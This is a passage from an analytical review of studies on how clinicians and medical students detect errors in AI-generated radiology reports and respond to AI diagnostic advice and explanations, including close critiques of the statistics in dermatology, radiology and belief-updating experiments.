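*GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), a summary from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study that put 150 errors into 100 radiology reports and mixed those reports with 100 unaltered ones. The errors included omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Although the readers' only task was to find errors, two senior radiologists found 89.3% of them on average, and two attending physicians and two residents found 80.0%.

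Many of these errors can be detected from the text, because when one sentence names the wrong side, another usually names the right one. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, argues that a system that compares the image with the words can catch errors that text-only tools cannot. Its example supports this only weakly, because a tool for finding left–right errors was 97.4% accurate with text queries and 98.3% accurate when it also queried the image. The gain was probably small because such errors tend to contradict the surrounding text.

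Some errors leave the report coherent. *ReXErr* (2024), a method developed with radiologists for generating realistic errors, distinguishes errors of content from errors of language and consistency. A content error, such as a false finding, need not contradict anything else in the report. Most studies that plant errors in text include few of this kind, because they can be undetectable without the X-ray. For example, a researcher could change "atelectasis" to "pneumonia" and adjust every finding to match.

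The kinds of errors tested in two studies of language models limit what the results can show. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025) had four models search for 397 planted errors. On average, the models found 73% of the mismatches between the findings and the final impression (the report's conclusion) and 70% of the errors of interpretation, such as attributing a finding to the wrong cause. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* used 1,024 faulty reports containing mislabelled anatomy, physiologically impossible findings, diagnostic inconsistencies or inappropriate recommendations. A knowledgeable reader could in principle find most of these errors without an image, so high scores on such tests would not show that a reader could catch a report that is coherent but describes the wrong disease.

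Readers may also notice invented findings but think they don't matter. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked errors in reports that contained up to seven planted ones. They marked an average of 4.2 errors per reading in reports with five to seven planted errors, and almost none in reports without any. The researchers had intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. *RadMatch* attributes this to added findings often being benign. That is reasonable when each finding is graded separately, but several invented findings that look harmless could together make a wrong diagnosis seem well supported.

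*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) came closer to clinical practice by giving readers the images. A radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting each report from either a template describing a normal scan or a draft that GPT-4 had written using the original report. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors, such as false or missing findings. Another radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports and found about 8 in the 30 that began as AI drafts and 11 in the 29 that began as templates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median time per report was 435 seconds with AI drafts and 573 seconds with templates.

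Acosta and colleagues also found no significant difference between the faulty drafts and the templates, but this is weak evidence that readers corrected the errors. Only about 15 reports began as faulty drafts, so the study could have missed a substantial effect. A draft with one planted error still listed the scan's other findings correctly, which gave its readers an advantage over those who started from a template. The software highlighted abnormal findings whether or not they were accurate, which could help a reader notice an invented finding but not a missing one. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a company that makes AI for radiology. The study didn't separate errors that contradicted the rest of the draft from errors that fitted it, so we can't tell which kind readers miss more often.

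### What ratings of a report measure

Developers often ask clinicians to rate reports instead of testing whether the clinicians catch errors. Zheng and colleagues had three board-certified dermatologists rate their melanoma system, which turns measurements of a lesion into a written report. Each dermatologist reviewed one report about the system as a whole and five about individual lesions, using Likert scales from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The average scores were 4.60 for interpretability, 4.50 for clarity, 4.40 for the usefulness of the measurements, 4.18 for consistency with clinical judgement and 4.00 for clinical applicability. The paper's conclusion cites a mean rating of 4.6, which is the score for interpretability alone, whereas the mean of all five scores is 4.34.

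The dermatologists also praised the system's diagnostic consistency and said it could increase clinicians' trust. Their ratings cannot show whether that trust would be justified. The system was about 93% accurate, so if the five lesions were a random sample, there was a 69% chance that it diagnosed all of them correctly and the dermatologists never rated a report with a wrong diagnosis. Zheng and colleagues do not compare the ratings of correct and incorrect reports, and a system whose wrong reports scored as highly as its correct ones could have received the same averages.

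"Consistency with clinical judgement" measures agreement with the rater rather than with the biopsy, so the score would be high if the dermatologist and the system both mistook a harmless mole for melanoma. The dermatologists also did not diagnose lesions both with and without the reports, so the ratings cannot show whether the reports would change anyone's decisions.

Ratings are more informative when researchers also count errors. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports on chest X-rays and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They recorded missed findings in 18.5% of evaluations of AI reports and 17.8% of evaluations of radiologists' reports. The acceptance rates alone would have suggested that the AI was nearly as good as the radiologists,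 without showing how often both missed findings.

### Fluent wording and empty reasons

A well-written report may also seem more accurate than it is, because people tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easier to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Coherence could have a similar effect, since a report whose parts all support one another has no inconsistency to prompt a second look.

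It is unclear how much this affects clinicians who use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to accept wrong output, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Rosenbacke (2025) reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians trusted AI more when it explained its advice. He suggests that explained advice fits better with evidence-based medicine, and warns that this can lead to overreliance. Isolating the effect of wording would require giving clinicians the same wrong diagnosis and findings, written smoothly in one version and awkwardly in another.

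Clinicians' confidence is no better as a guide to whether AI advice is right. In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners assessed skin lesions before and after receiving fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points.

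An explanation can also sound informative without giving a reason. "This is pneumonia because the appearance is typical of pneumonia" is phrased as an argument but only repeats the diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues accidentally trained a system to do something similar. Their list of reasons for diagnosing a nevus, or harmless mole, included "melanoma simulator", meaning a lesion that looks like melanoma but isn't. A dermatologist can say this only after ruling out melanoma by other means. The dermatologists who labelled the training images already knew each diagnosis, and one of them chose this label for most of the nevi. It became the system's most common explanation for a nevus. Many clinicians in the study disagreed with it, so experts do not accept every empty reason.

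### Trust and shared reasons

The same study tested whether clinicians trust an AI system more when its reasons match their own. The system searches an image for recognised features of melanoma, such as grey patterns or white lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. A total of 116 clinicians classified magnified images of skin lesions as melanoma or nevus. They worked alone at first, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. When working alone, they also chose their own reasons from the list that the system used, so the researchers could calculate the overlap:

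overlap = 2 × shared reasons ÷ (clinician's reasons + system's reasons)

If a clinician chose two features and the system named three, with one in common, the overlap would be 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. The average overlap between the system and clinicians was 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between pairs of clinicians. Chanda and colleagues describe this as strong alignment, but clinicians seldom agreed with one another on their reasons.

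When the clinician and the system gave the same diagnosis, trust rose only slightly with the overlap (a correlation of 0.087). The correlation was 0.23 when both diagnosed melanoma and −0.1 when both diagnosed a nevus, perhaps because of the "melanoma simulator" label. Clinicians seem to have judged the system mainly by whether it agreed with their own diagnosis. On a ten-point scale, their trust averaged 7.55 when it agreed and 4.80 when it didn't.

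Adding explanations to the AI's diagnosis raised clinicians' trust by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and nevi diagnosed correctly, rose only from 72.3% to 73.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. The 95% confidence interval for this change ran from a 1.2-point decrease to a 10.9-point increase, so explanations may have increased overreliance, but the study was too small to tell.

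### Evidence that explanations can help

Accuracy did improve in a later experiment. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas, while eye-tracking equipment recorded where they looked. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

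The new system was more accurate than the 2024 system and showed only its most confident explanation. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the longer lists in the earlier study may have confused clinicians. If so, a short explanation that is usually correct may help more than a complete list that includes doubtful findings.

However, the gain of 2.8 points was small. One more correct answer among 16 images raises balanced accuracy by 6.25 points, so the gain amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. The dermatologists also saw every image with plain AI first and with explanations later. No comparison group saw the images twice with plain AI, so part of the gain could have come from practice. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that physicians remember medical images poorly. This makes it less likely that the dermatologists recalled the images, but they could still have benefited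 from doing the task again.

In eye-tracking data, dermatologists who saw the AI's explanations fixed their gaze an average of 16.7 times when their diagnosis matched the system's and 22.7 times when it didn't. Each fixation lasted about 0.3 seconds, so they looked for roughly 5 seconds when they agreed and 7 when they disagreed. The pattern was the same when the AI gave no explanations. Difficult lesions may cause both disagreement and longer inspection, so disagreement may not explain the whole difference. Still, a clinician who looks less carefully after agreeing with the AI is less likely to notice when both are wrong.

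### When the clinician makes the same mistake

False confirmation occurs when a clinician has made a wrong diagnosis and the AI supports it. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler (2024) raised the problem in *False conflict and false confirmation errors are crucial components of AI accuracy*, a comment on the 2024 dermatology study. They distinguished it from false conflict, in which wrong advice leads a clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis, and from true conflict errors, in which a clinician rejects correct advice and keeps a wrong diagnosis. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) published counts of each in their reply.

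The counts below compare each clinician's unaided diagnosis with the one they gave at least two weeks later, when they had the AI's diagnosis and explanation. The best performers were the 15 clinicians who were more accurate than the AI.

| Unaided diagnosis | AI diagnosis | All 109: kept | All 109: changed | Best 15: kept | Best 15: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 795 | 58 | 145 | 8 |
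| Right | Wrong | 82 | 64 | 14 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 160 | 199 | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 131 | 19 | 12 | 1 |

Clinicians kept a diagnosis that matched the AI's almost as often when it was wrong (131 of 150 cases, or 87%) as when it was right (93%). When the AI contradicted a wrong diagnosis, clinicians kept it only 45% of the time.

In the study by Wies and colleagues, clinicians' first diagnoses were wrong in 30% of the cases that the AI got right and 51% of those that it got wrong. The paper describes the clinicians' correctness and the AI's as independent because the clinicians made these diagnoses without AI advice, but if the errors had been independent, about 100 would have been shared instead of 150. Some lesions are probably hard for everyone, and a system trained on dermatologists' annotations may also miss what dermatologists miss. Agreement was still useful evidence, since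 the clinicians' unaided diagnoses were wrong 34% of the time overall and 15% of the time when the AI agreed.

Among the best performers, wrong diagnoses rose from 26 without AI to 38 with it, out of 205. The reply attributes the 38 to "AI support", but its table shows that they come from the condition with explanations, so comparing them with the 26 can't show what the explanations added. The total rose because the clinicians abandoned 20 correct diagnoses and corrected only 8 wrong ones. False confirmation accounts for 12 of the 38 errors, but it did not contribute to the rise because those 12 diagnoses were already wrong before the clinicians saw any advice.

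In 8 of those 20 cases the AI had supported the correct diagnosis. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations might have caused such changes, but clinicians may also have judged the image differently after two weeks. Chance could explain part of the overall rise too. Each of the 15 had judged only about 14 lesions. If the researchers selected them for their unaided accuracy, some qualified partly by luck and would probably have done worse on a second attempt even without AI. The same effect would make the worst performers appear to improve. Their errors did fall from 145 to 99, although the advice probably helped too.

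Wies and colleagues compare AI advice with and without explanations only for cases where the clinician was wrong and the AI was right. The clinician still ended up wrong in 170 of 359 cases without explanations and 160 with them. They don't report this comparison for false confirmation, where the AI shares the clinician's error, so it remains unclear whether explanations make clinicians more or less likely to keep such an error.

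When shown explanations, clinicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI 195 times. In 131 of these cases they had already made that diagnosis on their own, so the advice changed their minds in at most 64. A trial that recorded only final diagnoses would count all 195 as overreliance. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* classifies lung cancer oncologists' errors the same way.

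False confirmation matters especially when hospitals use AI as a second opinion. *AI and XAI second opinion* describes a dispute between Kempt and Nagel, who would accept the AI's opinion unless it differs greatly from the physician's, and Jongsma and Sand, who want a second human opinion either way. In the dermatology data, calling in another dermatologist only after a disagreement would have missed all 150 shared errors, which made up 29% of the clinicians' original mistakes.

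## A model of how an explanation shifts a clinician's belief

How far a clinician should move towards an AI system's second opinion depends on how sure she was beforehand and how often the system is right. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates this shift with Bayes' rule, then adds a term for the explanation's own influence. It also reports an experiment with medical students that tested whether explanations move people too far.

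### Advice of known accuracy

In the model, a question has five possible answers, and the AI recommends the correct one 73% of the time. When it errs, it is equally likely to recommend any of the four wrong answers, so each has a probability of 27% ÷ 4, or 6.75%. Suppose that a clinician gave an answer a probability of p before the AI recommended it. Afterwards she should give it:

posterior = 0.73p ÷ [0.73p + 0.0675(1 − p)]

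The term 0.73p is the probability that this answer is correct and the AI recommends it, and 0.0675(1 − p) is the probability that another answer is correct but the AI recommends this one. If p is 0.30, the posterior is 0.219 ÷ 0.266, or about 0.82. The belief moves so far because the AI is almost 11 times as likely to recommend an answer when that answer is correct as when another one is. This likelihood ratio was only 1.14 for the opacity in the invented pneumonia case.

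The formula assumes that the clinician and the AI make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to make the same mistakes, as they did in the dermatology data, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists neglected these shared mistakes. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so people do not always trust AI advice too much.

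### Adding the pull of an explanation

Khanna and colleagues represent the explanation as extra weight on the recommended answer:

posterior = 0.73p × exp(λq) ÷ [0.73p × exp(λq) + 0.0675(1 − p)]

Here q is how good the explanation seems to the clinician, from 0 to 1, and λ is a positive number for how strongly that impression sways her. If λ is 1 and q is 0.69, the factor exp(λq) is about 2. If the clinician who started at 0.30 believes the AI is 84% accurate, she ends at 0.82 without an explanation and at about 0.90 with this one.

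The formula does not depend on whether the recommended answer is correct. Suppose the clinician initially gave a probability of 0.30 to answer A, 0.50 to answer B and 0.20 to the rest, and the AI recommends A. The explanation raises her belief in A from 0.82 to 0.90 either way. Her belief in the correct answer therefore rises by 8 percentage points if A is correct, but falls from 0.13 to 0.07, or about 6 points, if B is correct.

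Khanna and colleagues call this the "AI Transparency Paradox", but one would expect the same effect from anything that makes people follow advice more closely, such as exaggerating the AI's accuracy. The model's distinctive assumption is that explanations seem equally good, on average, whether the advice is right or wrong. The argument for this assumption is that a language model writes its explanation without access to the correct answer and can write fluently in support of any option. If so, readers would be mistaken to treat a good explanation as a sign of good advice.

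### An experiment with medical students

The participants were 257 students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese medical school affiliated with Zhongnan Hospital. Each worked through 15 written cases, each with five options. The paper usually calls the options diagnoses, but it describes the cases as prescription scenarios. The study's public registration, *Belief Updating under AI Advice* (Khanna, 2025), describes the options as treatments. The cases came from a bank of 817. ChatGPT-4o, which supplied the advice, was 73.4% accurate on that bank.

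For each case, students first divided 100% among the five options. They then predicted how much the advice would change their certainty, saw the advice and divided the 100% again. About half the students received explanations with the advice and the others did not. Within each half, some saw a single recommendation and others saw probabilities, such as 70% for B and 30% for A.

The students earned money for accurate beliefs:

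payment in yuan = 2 − Σ(p − x)²

In this formula, p is the probability a student gave to an option, and x is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Students earned 2 yuan for putting all the probability on the correct option, 1.2 yuan for splitting it evenly, and nothing for putting it all on a wrong option. Under this rule, they maximised their expected payment by reporting what they believed. Their final answers also determined a donation to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

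The main outcome was the average probability that students gave to the correct option after seeing the advice.

| Advice | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The AI was right 73% of the time, so explanations helped by 3.3 points on average (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would help on average whenever an AI was right more than 44% of the time. This calculation gives equal weight to a point gained from right advice and a point lost to wrong advice, which may not be appropriate for a treatment that could injure a patient.

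The estimate of harm is less certain than the estimate of benefit. In a regression that accounted for differences between students, the loss was 4.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 8.6), but that interval does not account for differences between cases. The students received 2,827 right recommendations and 1,028 wrong ones, which is exactly 11 and four per student, so they probably all saw the same 15 cases. If so, every result about wrong advice comes from four mistakes by ChatGPT-4o, and students might have found four other mistakes easier or harder to notice.

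The result also looks more exploratory in the registration than in the paper. The main outcomes Khanna registered are how far beliefs moved, how accurate the final beliefs were and how well students predicted the change, and none of these separates right advice from wrong advice.

### How much of the harm came from the explanation

Most of the drop in students' belief in the right answer came from the wrong recommendation itself. An undated draft of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, includes the students' beliefs before they saw the advice. Among students who first answered correctly and then received wrong advice, average belief in the right answer started at 79.9%. It fell to 35.7% after wrong advice without an explanation and to 21.3% after wrong advice with one. The recommendation alone therefore lowered belief by about 44 points, and the explanation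 lowered it by another 14.

Some of this fall was reasonable, since the students didn't know that the advice was wrong. If the AI's accuracy was 0.73, Bayes' rule implies that they should have kept at least 27% on the right answer, even if they had initially put all of the remaining 20% on the option the AI recommended. Students who saw explanations fell below that minimum, while those who saw only the advice stayed above it. This is some evidence that explanations moved students too far, but the instructions told them only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%. If a student assumed it was 80%, the minimum would be 20%, and a belief of 21.3% could be reasonable.

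Explanations were most useful to students who started with the wrong answer and then received correct advice. Their belief in the correct option was 8.4% at first, 74.6% after advice without an explanation, and 88.4% after advice with one. Even without an explanation, the advice raised their belief much further than the roughly 50% the formula predicts. One possible reason is that students recognised the correct treatment once the AI had named it. The model doesn't account for this, because it treats the recommendation as evidence only of what the AI chose.

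When both the student's first answer and the advice were wrong, explanations lowered the probability of the correct option from 4.9% to 3.6%. In these cases, the advice either confirmed the student's wrong answer or replaced it with another. Students already had little belief in the correct option, so it could not fall much further.

### Confidence and changes of mind

Khanna and colleagues measured confidence by squaring each student's five probabilities and adding the results. The score is 0.2 for an even split and 1 for complete certainty. Explanations raised the score from 0.890 to 0.922 when the advice was correct and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong. A student who put 94% on one option and 6% on another would score about 0.887, so students who read an explanation of wrong advice were typically close to certain. They were about as confident as students who received correct advice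 without an explanation.

Before seeing the advice, the students expected it to be somewhat more informative if it came with an explanation. Khanna and colleagues put the students' expectations on a scale from 0 (learning nothing) to 1 (becoming certain). In cases where the advice turned out to be right, the average was 0.78 without explanations and 0.82 with them, and where it turned out to be wrong, the average was 0.75 without and 0.77 with.

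The paper also claims that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong. Its evidence is the distance between each student's first and second sets of probabilities, which runs from 0 for no change to about 1.41 for a complete switch. Explanations increased the distance from 0.473 to 0.503 for right advice, and by more for wrong advice, from 0.677 to 0.761.

This does not show that students became less discerning. Suppose a student gives the right answer a probability of 80% and each of the others 5%, and updates by Bayes' rule, treating the advice as 73% accurate. Right advice raises her belief in the recommended option by 18 points, from 80% to 98%. Wrong advice raises it by 31 points, from 5% to 36%, because it starts lower and has more room to rise. If an explanation doubles the weight she gives the advice, her belief rises by only one more point when the advice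 is right but by 17 more when it is wrong. Her discernment has not changed, because she could not tell good advice from bad with or without the explanation, but her changes of mind still match the pattern the paper reports.

### Giving probabilities instead of one answer

Khanna and colleagues report that people became less careful when an AI gave explanations along with its probabilities, contrary to many researchers' hope that expressing uncertainty would have the opposite effect.

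| Advice | Single answer | Single answer with explanation | Probabilities | Probabilities with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 89.0% | 95.6% | 85.7% | 91.7% |
| Wrong | 10.4% | 7.3% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

When the advice was wrong, explanations reduced the probability of the correct option by 3.1 points if students saw a single answer and by 6.6 points if they saw probabilities. The paper suggests that students discounted an uncertain recommendation until an explanation gave them a convincing story for it.

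The two losses differ by 3.5 points, which could easily be due to chance, since the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 3.2 for that difference. Students who saw probabilities lost more because they started higher, and with explanations and wrong advice they still assigned 11.6% to the correct option, compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single answer. When the advice was right, students who saw probabilities did worse, assigning 91.7% to the correct option instead of 95.6%.

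The two formats also differed in more than how they expressed uncertainty. The model treats them as equivalent, on the grounds that "B" and "73% B, with the rest spread evenly" convey the same information. But the students in the probability group saw two suggested options, and "70% B, 30% A" singles out A as the main alternative. If A was sometimes correct when B was wrong, that would help explain why these students kept more belief in the correct option. An explanation that argued for B might then have drawn them away from it. The draft presents the comparison of formats as a check that the main result holds in both, whereas the December 2025 paper presents it as a test of a hypothesis that failed. A new experiment would be needed to establish that explanations and probabilities are a particularly bad combination.

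### Did students trust the AI too much?

To measure overtrust, Khanna and colleagues run Bayes' rule backwards. They take a student's belief in the recommended option before and after the advice and calculate how accurate she would have to think the AI was to justify the change:

implied accuracy = b(1 − p)/4 ÷ [p(1 − b) + b(1 − p)/4]

Here p is her belief before the advice and b is her belief afterwards. The paper gives the example of a student who moves from 0.30 to 0.85, and puts the implied accuracy at about 0.85. The formula gives 0.149 ÷ 0.194, or about 0.77, so the student has overtrusted the AI by only 4 points, not the 12 stated in the paper. Her belief would have to rise to 0.91 for the implied accuracy to be 0.85.

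The error affects only the illustration, not the experiment's averages. When the advice was right, the implied accuracy was 0.839 without explanations and 0.882 with them. When it was wrong, the figures were 0.758 and 0.792. The abstract reports that participants treated explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was, which is the gap between 0.882 and the AI's actual accuracy of 0.73. Without explanations, the gap was already 10.9 points, so explanations added only 4.3.

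By these averages, explanations did not make students worse at telling right advice from wrong. Students gave right advice more weight in both conditions, and the gap in implied accuracy between right and wrong advice was 8.1 points without explanations and 9.0 with them.

An implied accuracy above 0.73 need not be a mistake. The students did not know the exact figure, and some may have assumed that "above 70%" meant 80%. An explanation can also contain medical evidence. Suppose a student choosing an antibiotic has overlooked a penicillin allergy in the patient's history. The AI recommends a non-penicillin antibiotic and mentions the allergy. She checks the history, rules out the penicillins and raises her belief in the recommended drug from 0.30 to 0.97. The formula gives an implied accuracy of 0.95, which would count as overtrust, although she has reasoned correctly from a fact she could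 verify.

An experimenter could separate persuasion from evidence by showing some students the relevant fact, here the allergy, without a recommendation. If the allergy alone shifted their belief as much as the full explanation did, the explanation would have worked by informing them. Khanna and colleagues' experiment had no such group, so its results cannot show how much of the extra shift came from fluent wording and how much from medical content.

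### Are wrong explanations equally convincing?

The model's central assumption is that explanations seem equally good for right and wrong advice, but Khanna and colleagues did not measure how good they seemed. The students did not rate the explanations, and the results do not report values for q or λ. Explanations increased the influence of both kinds of advice in the experiment, but this would also happen if explanations of right advice were better and those of wrong advice were still fairly convincing.

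Other evidence suggests that explanations for correct and wrong advice differ in content. In Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray trial, explanations tended to be more correct when the advice was correct. The mammography models described earlier rarely gave a correct explanation for a wrong answer. A reader who checks the stated findings therefore has a way to tell good advice from bad, which the belief model rules out. These results don't directly refute the model's assumption, because a false explanation can still seem good to a reader who doesn't check it.

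The experiment gives weak evidence of such a difference. In the model's terms, the average implied accuracies suggest that explanations multiplied the weight of right advice by about 1.4 and the weight of wrong advice by about 1.2. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true factors could be equal.

In the model, an explanation also cannot reduce belief in the advice. Because λ is positive and q cannot be negative, exp(λq) is never less than 1, so the worst possible explanation has no effect. Yet a physician who read "pneumonia, because of the portable marker" would trust the diagnosis less than if she had read only "pneumonia". *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found this effect in a non-medical task. When an explanation made the AI's mistake obvious, people accepted the wrong advice 0% of the time on average, less often than when they saw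 only the AI's prediction. A more realistic model would let the factor fall below 1 when a reader finds a false claim or a bad argument.

The benefits and harms also don't always appear together. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 novice medical students and found that misleading explanations lowered their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. A trial of that size could have missed a modest benefit, but its results don't support the idea that explanations add the same weight to all advice.

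It is also unclear how far results from students apply to practising clinicians. Khanna and colleagues argue that busy physicians would probably be more susceptible, which would make their own estimates conservative. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians' accuracy held steady when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale, and resistance grew with clinical experience. The task also matters, because a student choosing a treatment from five options has all the evidence in a short text, whereas a radiologist can compare an explanation with an image.

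### Who gained and who lost

Khanna and colleagues split the students at the median twice, once by the accuracy of their first answers and once by their initial confidence. The table shows how explanations changed the probability of the correct option in each group. The last column weights the two effects by 73% and 27%.

| First answers | Initial confidence | Right advice | Wrong advice | Average effect |
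|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | High | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
| More accurate | Low | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| Less accurate | High | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Less accurate | Low | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

The paper calls students with accurate first answers and low confidence "humble experts", and concludes that explanations harm them while helping "overconfident novices". Both groups were students, so "expert" means only that they did better than the median participant. The "humble experts" lost an average of 0.7 points, which is too small to distinguish from no effect, given the standard errors.

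The "humble experts'" loss of 12.4 points when the advice was wrong is more substantial. They chose the correct option 22.4% of the time without an explanation and 10.0% with one. Some of them may have doubted the bare advice for good reasons and then dropped those doubts because of the explanation. But the less accurate students had little to lose, since they chose the correct option only about 9–11% of the time after bare wrong advice. The confident ones among them lost 3.7 of 8.6 points, or 43%, compared with 55% for the "humble experts". In a regression that tested whether wrong explanations did more harm to accurate students, the difference was not statistically significant.

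### Should systems explain only some of their advice?

Based on these results, Khanna and colleagues propose that AI systems give explanations selectively. For example, they estimate that explaining advice only to less competent clinicians would raise the probability of the correct option by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 points if everyone received explanations.

The 4.7 points are the average gain among the less competent half of users, while the 3.3 points are the average over all users, so the two figures are not comparable. Together they imply that the more competent half gained about 1.9 points. Under the selective policy, that half would receive no explanations and gain nothing, which would reduce the average gain over all users to about 2.4 points. Explaining the advice to everyone would therefore be better. Withholding explanations from the more competent half would raise the average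 only if explanations harmed that half overall.

An appendix reports a net loss of 2.0 points for the most accurate quarter of students, but this doesn't match its other figures. It reports that these students gained 4.2 points from explanations of right advice and lost 10.0 from explanations of wrong advice. Weighted by 73% and 27%, these give a net gain of 0.4 points.

The other version would explain advice only when the AI's confidence was above a threshold. The paper's estimated gain is 4.4 points in the 52% of cases where the policy would apply, or about 2.3 points averaged over all cases. Such a policy needs a confidence score that is noticeably lower when the AI is wrong, but the threshold in this experiment did little to separate right advice from wrong. The AI was right in 74.4% of the cases above it, compared with about 73% overall.

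The paper also estimates the gains in money, at $1.82 billion a year for universal explanations and $2.59 billion for explanations to less competent users. It assumes 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per diagnostic error. With a gain of 3.3 points, the result should be about $181 billion, a hundred times the published $1.82 billion. Even with the arithmetic corrected, the estimate would be unreliable because it treats each point gained in probability as a one-point drop in the error rate, assumes that clinicians worldwide would respond as these students did, and gives every error the same cost.

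Khanna and colleagues use these figures to argue against general requirements for explanations, such as those they attribute to the EU's AI Act. They also propose that regulators require developers to test in randomised trials whether explanations improve decisions in the setting where clinicians will use them. That proposal does not depend on the welfare calculation, and the uncertainty about four wrong recommendations to medical students is a good reason to adopt it.

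## Trials with wrong AI readings of medical images

Clinicians who can check an explanation against an X-ray might catch more false reasons than the medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, who had only written cases. Several trials have tested this by giving clinicians wrong AI readings of medical images. The most detailed, by Kayser and colleagues, compared textual explanations, saliency maps and a combination of both.

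### The same advice in four versions

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students, mainly from the UK and Romania. All had some training in reading chest X-rays, and some were trainee radiologists, but none had yet qualified in radiology. The team wanted people who knew enough to disagree with an AI system but would still pay attention to it.

Each participant read 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. Every case came with a short patient history and one finding proposed by the AI, such as pneumonia, atelectasis or heart failure. In one block, participants saw the proposed finding without an explanation. The other three blocks added a saliency map, a textual explanation, or both. Participants rated the finding as "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". They received a voucher worth $38 for about an hour's work, and the most accurate fifth received double.

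The team told participants that each block used a different AI model, so that their opinion of one would not carry over to the next, but the same image network made all the predictions. Each X-ray appeared equally often in all four conditions, and the order of the blocks varied at random. This design separates the effect of an explanation from that of the advice, because some participants saw the same wrong advice on its own that others saw with text, a map or both.

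The AI was right about 56 of the 80 X-rays (70%) and wrong about 24. Each participant therefore got wrong advice on six X-rays in each block, which gives 510 readings with wrong advice per condition. The AI never called an X-ray normal, so all of its mistakes were false alarms. The trial can't show how explanations affect clinicians when an AI misses a disease, as two of Kale and Bajwa's models did with every pneumothorax.

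Three experienced radiologists decided by majority vote whether the advice was right. They agreed only moderately, with kappa scores of 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The team excluded films that one radiologist had marked "definitely present" and another "not present", but a film could still have two votes for "not present" and one for "maybe present". A participant who answered "maybe" for such a film agreed with one of the three radiologists but presumably still lost the point.

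### Revealing, confusing, misleading and convincing explanations

The radiologists also rated the factual correctness of every explanation from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues split these ratings at the median and combined them with whether the advice was right, which produced four groups.

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Revealing: the poor explanation may expose the error | Misleading: the good explanation may hide the error |
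| Right advice | Confusing: the poor explanation may cast doubt on a correct finding | Convincing: the good explanation supports a correct finding |

In the team's example of a revealing explanation, the AI wrongly proposed atelectasis, and participants who saw its poor explanations did better than those who saw only the advice. In the confusing example, the AI correctly found aspiration, in which food or fluid has entered the lungs, but poor explanations made participants less accurate. The misleading example was the false diagnosis of bleeding into the air sacs, mentioned earlier, and the convincing one was a correct diagnosis of pneumonia. The invented patient with the collapsed lung would belong in the misleading category, because she has a real opacity but not pneumonia.

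When the advice was right, the radiologists rated how correctly the explanation accounted for it. When the advice was wrong, they instead rated how correctly the explanation highlighted findings that would be relevant to the proposed diagnosis. A high correctness score for an explanation of wrong advice therefore means that the film contains real features that point towards the wrong diagnosis.

Films like that would probably fool some readers without any explanation, so lower accuracy in the misleading cell than in the revealing cell would not prove that the explanations misled readers. The team selected films whose explanations already differed in quality, rather than writing a good and a bad explanation for the same film. Comparing conditions within a cell is much safer because the films are then roughly the same.

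The ratings also don't measure faithfulness, which is whether an explanation shows what produced the AI's output. The trial varied how much of an explanation correctly described the patient's film, so we can't use it to judge whether faithful explanations would help clinicians catch the AI's errors.

### Text and wrong advice

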